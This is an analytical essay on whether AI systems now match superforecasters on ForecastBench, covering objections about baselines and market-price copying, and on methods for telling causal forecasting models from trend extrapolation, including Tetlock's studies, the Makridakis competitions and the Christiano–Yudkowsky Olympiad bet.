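The institute published the panel's own forecasts for ForecastBench on 23 February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the summary and some of the respondents' reasons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

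The institute's summary uses the words "surpass" and "beat", while the trend line gave a date for parity. The choice of criterion could move the date by years. Suppose the gap between an AI model and the superforecasters has a standard error of 0.01, and AI models improve by 0.016 a year. An AI model becomes "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters, by the usual one-sided test, once it is less than about 0.016 behind, a year before the scores meet. It is clearly better only when it is 0.016 ahead, a year after they meet. If the trend line crosses in November 2026, AI models would then be clearly better in late 2027, close to the superforecasters' date of 2028.

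If a single better score counts as "beat", the date is earlier. One respondent pointed out that AI systems enter every two weeks, so that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The best of many entries will probably reach the mark before any of them is truly that accurate.

Some panelists gave reasons to expect a departure from the trend. One superforecaster thought the last improvement would be "brutally hard" because it required excellent calibration and the restraint to avoid overconfidence. Others expected AI to win early but thought it would mean little, since many questions depend more on access to data than on judgement. Two people who agreed on 2028 could therefore disagree about what AI would be able to do by then. The trend line had been public for four months when the survey results came out, so some respondents may have started from it and moved the date later.

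### The claim of parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The leading system came from Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. The institute tested whether each was as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. On a bell curve, these correspond to a gap of about a quarter of a standard error for Cassi and about one standard error for the others. Cassi's result is close to a tie, but the others could still be well behind the superforecasters.

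Cassi's system also scored higher than the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system in the institute's tests had done before. The institute gives this result more weight than success on dataset questions, where AI models have an advantage in looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened.

Taken at face value, the overall claim came four months before the projected date. That is a good result for a straight-line projection, but the interval covered more than two years, and the systems had changed. The October line mostly followed AI models given simple prompts and no access to news, and Bastani and colleagues had warned that better methods would probably raise the scores. Cassi's system searches for current information, combines forecasts from several AI models and has another model review their reasoning. The line had not measured progress in this kind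 of engineering. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts general-purpose AI models about six months behind such specialised systems. If that is right, they would match the superforecasters around the end of the year, even closer to the projected date.

### Objections to the human baseline

Later that month, the company Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a human result from two years earlier. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. The institute had listed the old baseline among its caveats, and said that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. It also called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

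A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted that the comparison favours the superforecasters, because their score is for their median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. At the time, they were being compared with single AI models. Cassi's system is a group of AI models, so the objection is weaker now.

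*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, shows how little human data there is. By August, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, yet together they counted as much as 521 dataset questions. On those 57, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, so its lead of 0.0047 is small compared with the uncertainty in the human score alone.

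Dominus also tested the difficulty adjustment, which would be unfair if some kinds of question made it easier to improve on the market. Forecasters did tend to do better relative to the market when its price was close to 50%. But correcting for this only changed the superforecasters' score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, because their questions were not unusual enough for it to matter. Dominus checked only market questions, so the adjustment could still be unfair for dataset questions.

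A simpler problem is that published scores from different dates may not be comparable. In March 2026 the institute began to report a "Brier Index", where higher is better and answering 50% every time gives 50. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the constant in the formula had risen as harder questions entered the pool. Anyone who compared an AI model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have underestimated the model.

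### Copying market prices

Good Judgment also complained that the July announcement did not mention copying, and that nobody had examined whether the leading systems were "aggregating market prices with extra steps". But the institute had described part of Cassi's method in January. When the system's forecast differs a lot from the market price, an AI model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap to the superforecasters at the time.

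Using market prices is legitimate, and the superforecasters had them too. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed "about right". Forecasts should be compared with the price itself to see whether they add anything. Dominus calculated that someone who submitted the given price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. The institute's own AI models scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them, so even with prices they did worse than they would have by copying the price.

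Of 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to leave these p-values uncorrected because other people had singled out both in July. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before the questions resolved, but it is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored well on largely the same questions.

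The price in the prompt is also ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Fresher prices have Brier scores about 0.0076 lower, a larger gap than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters, so looking up the latest price gives a system a real advantage over using the price in the prompt. The superforecasters could also search the web, and it isn't known how often either side did this. The institute told Dominus that it measures difficulty by the price on the due date because entrants may use outside tools.

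### Newer human forecasts

The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. It does not appear to have published the results by the start of December. Good Judgment had argued that another single round would only "reset the clock". It wants a continuing contest on topics that decision-makers choose, in which people can update their forecasts.

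Metaculus runs its own contest between AI systems and people, with new human forecasts each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In July, Good Judgment had cited this contest as one where the professionals always led "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

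These results make it unlikely that the near-tie on ForecastBench comes only from its old human baseline, but they don't show that the two sides are equal in every respect. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so the result depends on which systems are in the team. The contest also uses short-term questions, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that most resolved questions on ForecastBench are short-term too.

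AI systems may be further behind on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute tested these about a year earlier and found that AI models did significantly worse on them. People at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions and were preparing a new test.

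## How to tell a predictive model from a trend line in a forecaster's record

The straight line fitted to ForecastBench scores projected parity with superforecasters within about four months of the claimed date, although it did not explain why AI systems were getting better at forecasting. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has a predictive model, because a trend line can score just as well while the trend holds.

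The analyst who forecasts the invented benchmark from computing power makes the same forecast as the trend line as long as computing power grows at its usual rate. If both forecasts also have the same margin of error, every possible result is as probable under one as under the other, so no result can favour either. When faster growth leads her to forecast 70% against the line's 60%, a result can favour one of them, but not by much. If both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, a score of exactly 70% is only 1.65 times as probable under her forecast as under the line's.

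Five tests can reveal more: comparing a forecaster's accuracy with that of an extrapolation baseline, measuring accuracy when a trend breaks, checking later whether the causes the forecaster named held up, asking for conditional forecasts ("if computing power doubles, then…"), and analyzing forecasters' written reasons.

### Beating the trend line

A forecaster who beats an extrapolation baseline over many questions probably has information that the baseline lacks. For this comparison, the baseline should be fixed in advance, use the same data as the forecaster, and have its own margin of error. Even then, the forecaster may only have used a better trend line, for example one that starts in a later year. A forecaster with a sound causal account may also do no better than the baseline until the trend changes.

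The best-known such comparison comes from politics and economics. Over almost 20 years, Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), an online debate, that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everyone. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, identifies them as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities.

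The economist Bryan Caplan objected that hard questions with a fixed list of answers help the random guesser, because the list rules out absurd answers such as growth of a million per cent. Collins largely accepts this but thinks the experts should be compared with the extrapolation algorithms, and they did badly against those too. The experts may have had better methods than they used, since they were filling in a survey with little at stake. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that experts struggle to beat very simple baselines on some kinds of question, but he denies thinking they are useless.

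Even a model with a high success rate needs to be compared with a simpler method. In the Cato Unbound debate, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita described a causal model based on game theory. It uses facts from experts about what each party wants and how much influence each has to calculate what the parties will do. He cited assessments that found such methods about 90% accurate. Gardner and Tetlock replied that the model should be required to beat the average forecast of the same experts, and that researchers should test its parts separately to see which ones add accuracy.

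The Makridakis competitions compare statistical methods on large collections of data series. In a 1979 forerunner, a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast was on average 1.4% more accurate than the sophisticated Box–Jenkins method (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020, *The M4 competition*). Simple methods continued to do well for two decades. Then a hybrid of statistics and machine learning won the fourth competition, M4, which used 100,000 series. The hybrid was 19.3% more accurate than the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast and 9.4% more accurate than a combination of simple methods.

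Complexity alone did not make forecasts more accurate. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat the combination of simple methods, and only one beat the adjusted no-change forecast. In the 2024 VN1 contest, "surprisingly few" entrants beat a no-change forecast, according to Foresight (2025), a journal for professional forecasters.

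These contests mostly compare different ways of extending a series from its own past, so the M4 winner extrapolated better than its rivals but may have had no account of causes. The fifth competition, on retail sales, came closer to testing causal knowledge because entrants could use explanatory variables. Its organisers recorded ten predictions about the results five days before the launch. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* reports that explanatory variables and special days remained critical for accuracy. A forecaster who knows that a holiday is coming can predict a jump not yet visible in the sales figures.

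### When the trend breaks

A baseline that extends the past trend will miss every turning point. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) lists the belief that patterns will stay constant among the mistakes that misled the field. A forecaster who understands causes should do better when a pattern changes, so accuracy then is a natural test of that understanding.

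But other methods miss turning points too. Makridakis and colleagues describe a "complete failure" by professional organisations to predict the recession of 2007–08, and say that technology forecasters missed the computer, the internet and the mobile phone. They also find that simple methods tend to lose less accuracy than sophisticated ones when the underlying process changes. A trend line's failure to predict a turning point is a reason to prefer another method only if that method would have predicted it.

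The test can also reward people who always predict a break. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in nine years out of ten and by 30 points in the other year. A trend line always forecasts 10, and an alarmist always forecasts 30. If we score only the year of the break, the alarmist is exactly right and the line misses by 20 points. Over all ten years, the alarmist misses by an average of 18 points and the line by 2.

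Gardner and Tetlock found something similar among "hedgehogs", their name for experts who apply one big idea to everything. When something really surprising happened, a hedgehog had usually predicted it, but hedgehogs also raised many false alarms. The organisers of a forecasting contest can allow for this by defining a break in advance, for example as a yearly gain at least twice the trend, asking for its probability every year, and scoring the forecasts for quiet years as well as surprising ones. If breaks are rare, this will take many years or many separate series.

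### Checking causes and conditions

If a forecaster names the causes of progress and estimates how much each will contribute, other people can check those estimates as well as the total. Steinhardt graded his own reasons this way. To do this, people need later measurements of each cause, which companies seldom publish for their leading systems.

Even with complete data, it may be unclear how much each change contributed to a gain. Suppose better training text alone adds 4 points to a score, better prompting alone adds 4, and the two together add 12. The extra 4 points come from the combination, so a forecaster who credited most of the gain to text and one who credited most of it to prompting could both claim to be right.

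Conditional forecasts distinguish a predictive model from a trend line more directly, because someone who only extends a line has no reason to change her forecast when the condition changes. John Cochrane, an economist in the Cato Unbound debate, argued that economists should be judged mainly on forecasts of this kind, such as what a tax rise would do to revenue. He conceded that large models of the economy's structure are no better than simple correlations at predicting just what will happen next.

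Robin Hanson, another participant, replied that organisers can score conditional forecasts by waiting to see which conditions come true. They must discard the other forecasts, so if a condition holds in one case out of five, they need about five times as many questions to get the same number of scores. Gardner and Tetlock pointed out that the actual policy is often only close to the one a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who was wrong can say that the condition was never met.

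A conditional forecast can be correct even if it rests only on a correlation. In Cochrane's example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helps predict recessions, but a government that changed the gap would not necessarily change the economy. In AI, companies might buy more chips because a new training method has already started to raise scores. "If computing power doubles, scores will rise" would then be a good forecast even if the extra chips did nothing. To test whether more computing power raises scores, someone has to change the amount of computing power for reasons unrelated to expected progress.

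Many conditional beliefs about AI are impossible to score soon. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked researchers how inputs such as hardware progress affect the rate of AI research, but nobody can observe what that rate would have been with different hardware. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reports answers that imply conditional forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The outcome may not be known this century.

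### Forecasts with no trend to extend

Predictions about single machine-learning experiments avoid some of these problems. "If we change the code in this way, the score will rise by this much" is a conditional forecast, and the researcher can make the condition true by running the experiment. That particular change also has no past series of results, so a forecaster can't just extend a trend line.

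In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models as forecasters of this kind. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to solutions for eight past data-science contests. Half the changes were meant to raise the score and half to lower it. Each forecaster saw the task, the current code and score, the proposed change and the new code, then predicted the new score. The study excluded 19 of the changes because of failed runs or unusable predictions.

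The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of change correctly 82% of the time, and the actual changes accounted for 49% of the variation in its predictions (R² = 0.49). For Kimi K3, the weakest, the figures were 69% and 13%. Both can still be compared with a baseline that always predicts no change. If the average change was close to zero, the published figures imply skill scores against that baseline of about 0.46 for Opus 5.5 and 0.08 for Kimi K3, using squared errors.

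Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated the changes, because a true change of 1 unit went with a predicted change of only 0.61 units for Opus 5.5 and less for the others. But a well-calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would produce the same pattern, since she can't predict the part of a large change that comes from causes she doesn't know about. The average actual change that follows a given prediction is more useful to someone reading a forecast. Dividing R² by the slope gives 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80, so when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8 units, and by this measure the model slightly overestimated the changes.

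The results suggest that the forecasters know something about what makes experiments work, but they don't establish that the forecasters have a causal model. An AI model could have learned from its training data that averaging two systems usually helps, and applied that rule without knowing why it works. The three strongest forecasters did worse when the researchers hid the new code, which suggests that they used details of the particular change. But most of those differences were within the margin of error.

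### Reading the reasons

A forecaster's written reasons can show whether they extended a line, thought about causes or guessed. Tetlock's work gives some reason to think they can also help predict accuracy. He found that experts attached to a theory, whom he called hedgehogs, were less accurate than foxes, who drew on many ideas and often qualified their arguments. Hedgehogs were more likely to write "moreover" than "however". This difference in style distinguished good forecasters from poor ones better than qualifications or access to classified information did. Because the hedgehogs' attachment to a theory went with worse forecasts, a causal explanation in a forecaster's notes doesn't guarantee accuracy.

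Forecasters have to write down their reasons before the outcome is known. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts later remembered giving higher probabilities to events that happened than they actually had. Even reasons written in time may not explain the forecast, because people can choose a number first and justify it afterwards. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded persuasive explanations. Participants therefore had a motive to write what would convince others, which may differ from what had convinced them.

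A careful study would give forecasters' explanations to readers who don't know the outcomes and have them mark whether each one cites a trend, a cause, both or neither. It would then compare the forecasters' accuracy on questions where the trend held and where it broke. If those who cited causes were more accurate only when trends broke, that would be good evidence that they were using predictive models.

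### How the AI cases do on the tests

In the table, a dash marks data that nobody appears to have collected.

| Case | Against a trend line | When a trend broke | Causes checked | Conditional forecasts | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt on MATH and MMLU, 2023 | Closer on MATH, level on MMLU | No clear break | Yes, by himself | Rough guesses | His own |
| Metaculus tournament | A few series only | Missed the 2022 fall in technology shares | – | – | – |
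| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Individuals no better; AI not separated | Gave Olympiad gold 2.3% and 8.6% | – | Risk if AGI exists by 2070; not yet due | Team summaries |
| Survey for 2025 | Slightly worse on two benchmarks | Far too low on FrontierMath before o3 | – | – | A few dozen |
| METR's trend and the sigmoid | Both are fitted curves | Both far too low by early 2026 | – | – | Not applicable |
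| AI 2027 | No baseline in the grading | Forecast a speed-up; main test due at the end of 2026 | Research speed-up, graded by the authors | Newer dates assume no deliberate slowdown | Published simulation |
| Expert panel (LEAP) | No formal scores yet | No formal scores yet | – | – | Collected with forecasts |

Only Steinhardt's forecasts have results for both a trend baseline and the stated causes, and they cover just two questions. None of the cases has a scored set of conditional forecasts. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend more conditional questions, mainly because policymakers need to know how their choices would change the outcome. They also list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's gaps. Language models drafted most of the study's text, and researchers checked it.

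### The odds on an Olympiad gold medal

When there is no large record of forecasts to score, people sometimes look for one question on which two views of AI progress disagree. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI would probably advance fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, thought sudden jumps more likely. After an exchange in November 2021, they chose the question of whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

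In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded a probability of 8% that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and 4% that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and according to a comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result.

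The likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened:

gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour

no gold: 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10 in Christiano's favour

Someone who had considered the two equally reliable would now give Yudkowsky odds of 2 to 1, up from 50% to 67%. Christiano expressed such changes in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

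A question like this was unlikely to provide much evidence either way. If 16% was the correct probability, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take about 87 independent questions to reach expected odds of 20 to 1. One commenter thought that even a ratio of 2 was far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the question. Christiano largely agreed that readers need not follow the formula.

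The ratio also compares only two forecasts, and including others complicates the result. Another commenter gave gold a 30% chance and explained it as "just an intuition". Judged on this event alone, that forecast ranks first, beating Yudkowsky's by almost 2 to 1 and Christiano's by almost 4 to 1. Christiano's 8% beats the 2.3% from the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by about 3.5 to 1.

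Christiano had warned that the bet was a poor test of his wider views. He said there was "~no trend to extrapolate" in Olympiad results. He expected continuous progress mainly in crowded fields, and few people had invested in AI systems that prove theorems. He also thought winning gold depended partly on luck, because some years' problems suit machines. He still said that an AI gold would raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%, a larger change than the result's connection to his main arguments might suggest.

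The path to gold fits either view. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, enough for silver. No AI system had reached gold before the 2025 contest (Epoch AI, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, 2025), so gold was one step up from the year before. But solving four problems in 2024 was already well beyond what most people had expected in 2021. A sharper question would have been how likely an AI was to go from no medal to gold within a single year. The two men looked for other disagreements, including claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear ones that would resolve early enough.

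### Is extrapolation a fault?

The evidence from Tetlock's experts and the Makridakis competitions suggests that extending a trend is often the best available way to predict what will happen next. Grace and colleagues apply this to AI. They note that long-run progress in computer hardware, genome sequencing and solar energy has been "impressively regular", as has AI performance on several tasks, and that experts could use this regularity. They also admit that Tetlock's results are a reason to doubt experts, and that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

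More causal detail can make forecasts worse. In one of Tetlock's exercises, which Collins describes, experts judged whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple outcomes correctly added up to 1. After they divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible enough to deserve a substantial probability. Scaling the totals back to 1 didn't restore their accuracy, and the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

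A forecaster may also have causal reasons for trusting a trend line. If a year's progress comes from 100 independent advances of similar average size, and the uncertainty in each is as large as its average size, the total will typically vary by only about 10%. With four such advances, it would vary by 50%. Someone who believes that many separate teams contribute to progress should therefore expect a steady trend, and should expect larger jumps in a field with few teams. Sarma and colleagues argue that some AI trends deserve trust because growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware. A chart of a forecast based on either causal argument could look exactly like a naive extrapolation.

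The strongest objection to a bare trend line is that it doesn't show when the trend will stop or what would happen if a government restricted chip sales. The same data can also produce several trend lines. METR's data gave doubling times from 89 to 207 days, depending on the task suite and the starting year, so a forecaster had to judge which rate would continue. A causal argument can support that judgement even if the final forecast is a straight line.

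It is misleading to present a trend line as if it came with a reason to expect the trend to continue when it doesn't. A forecaster who has such a reason can register it along with the number. She might write that METR's time horizons will keep doubling every four months as long as spending on training at least doubles each year. If spending stalls and horizons keep growing at the same rate, her reason will have been wrong even though her number was right.
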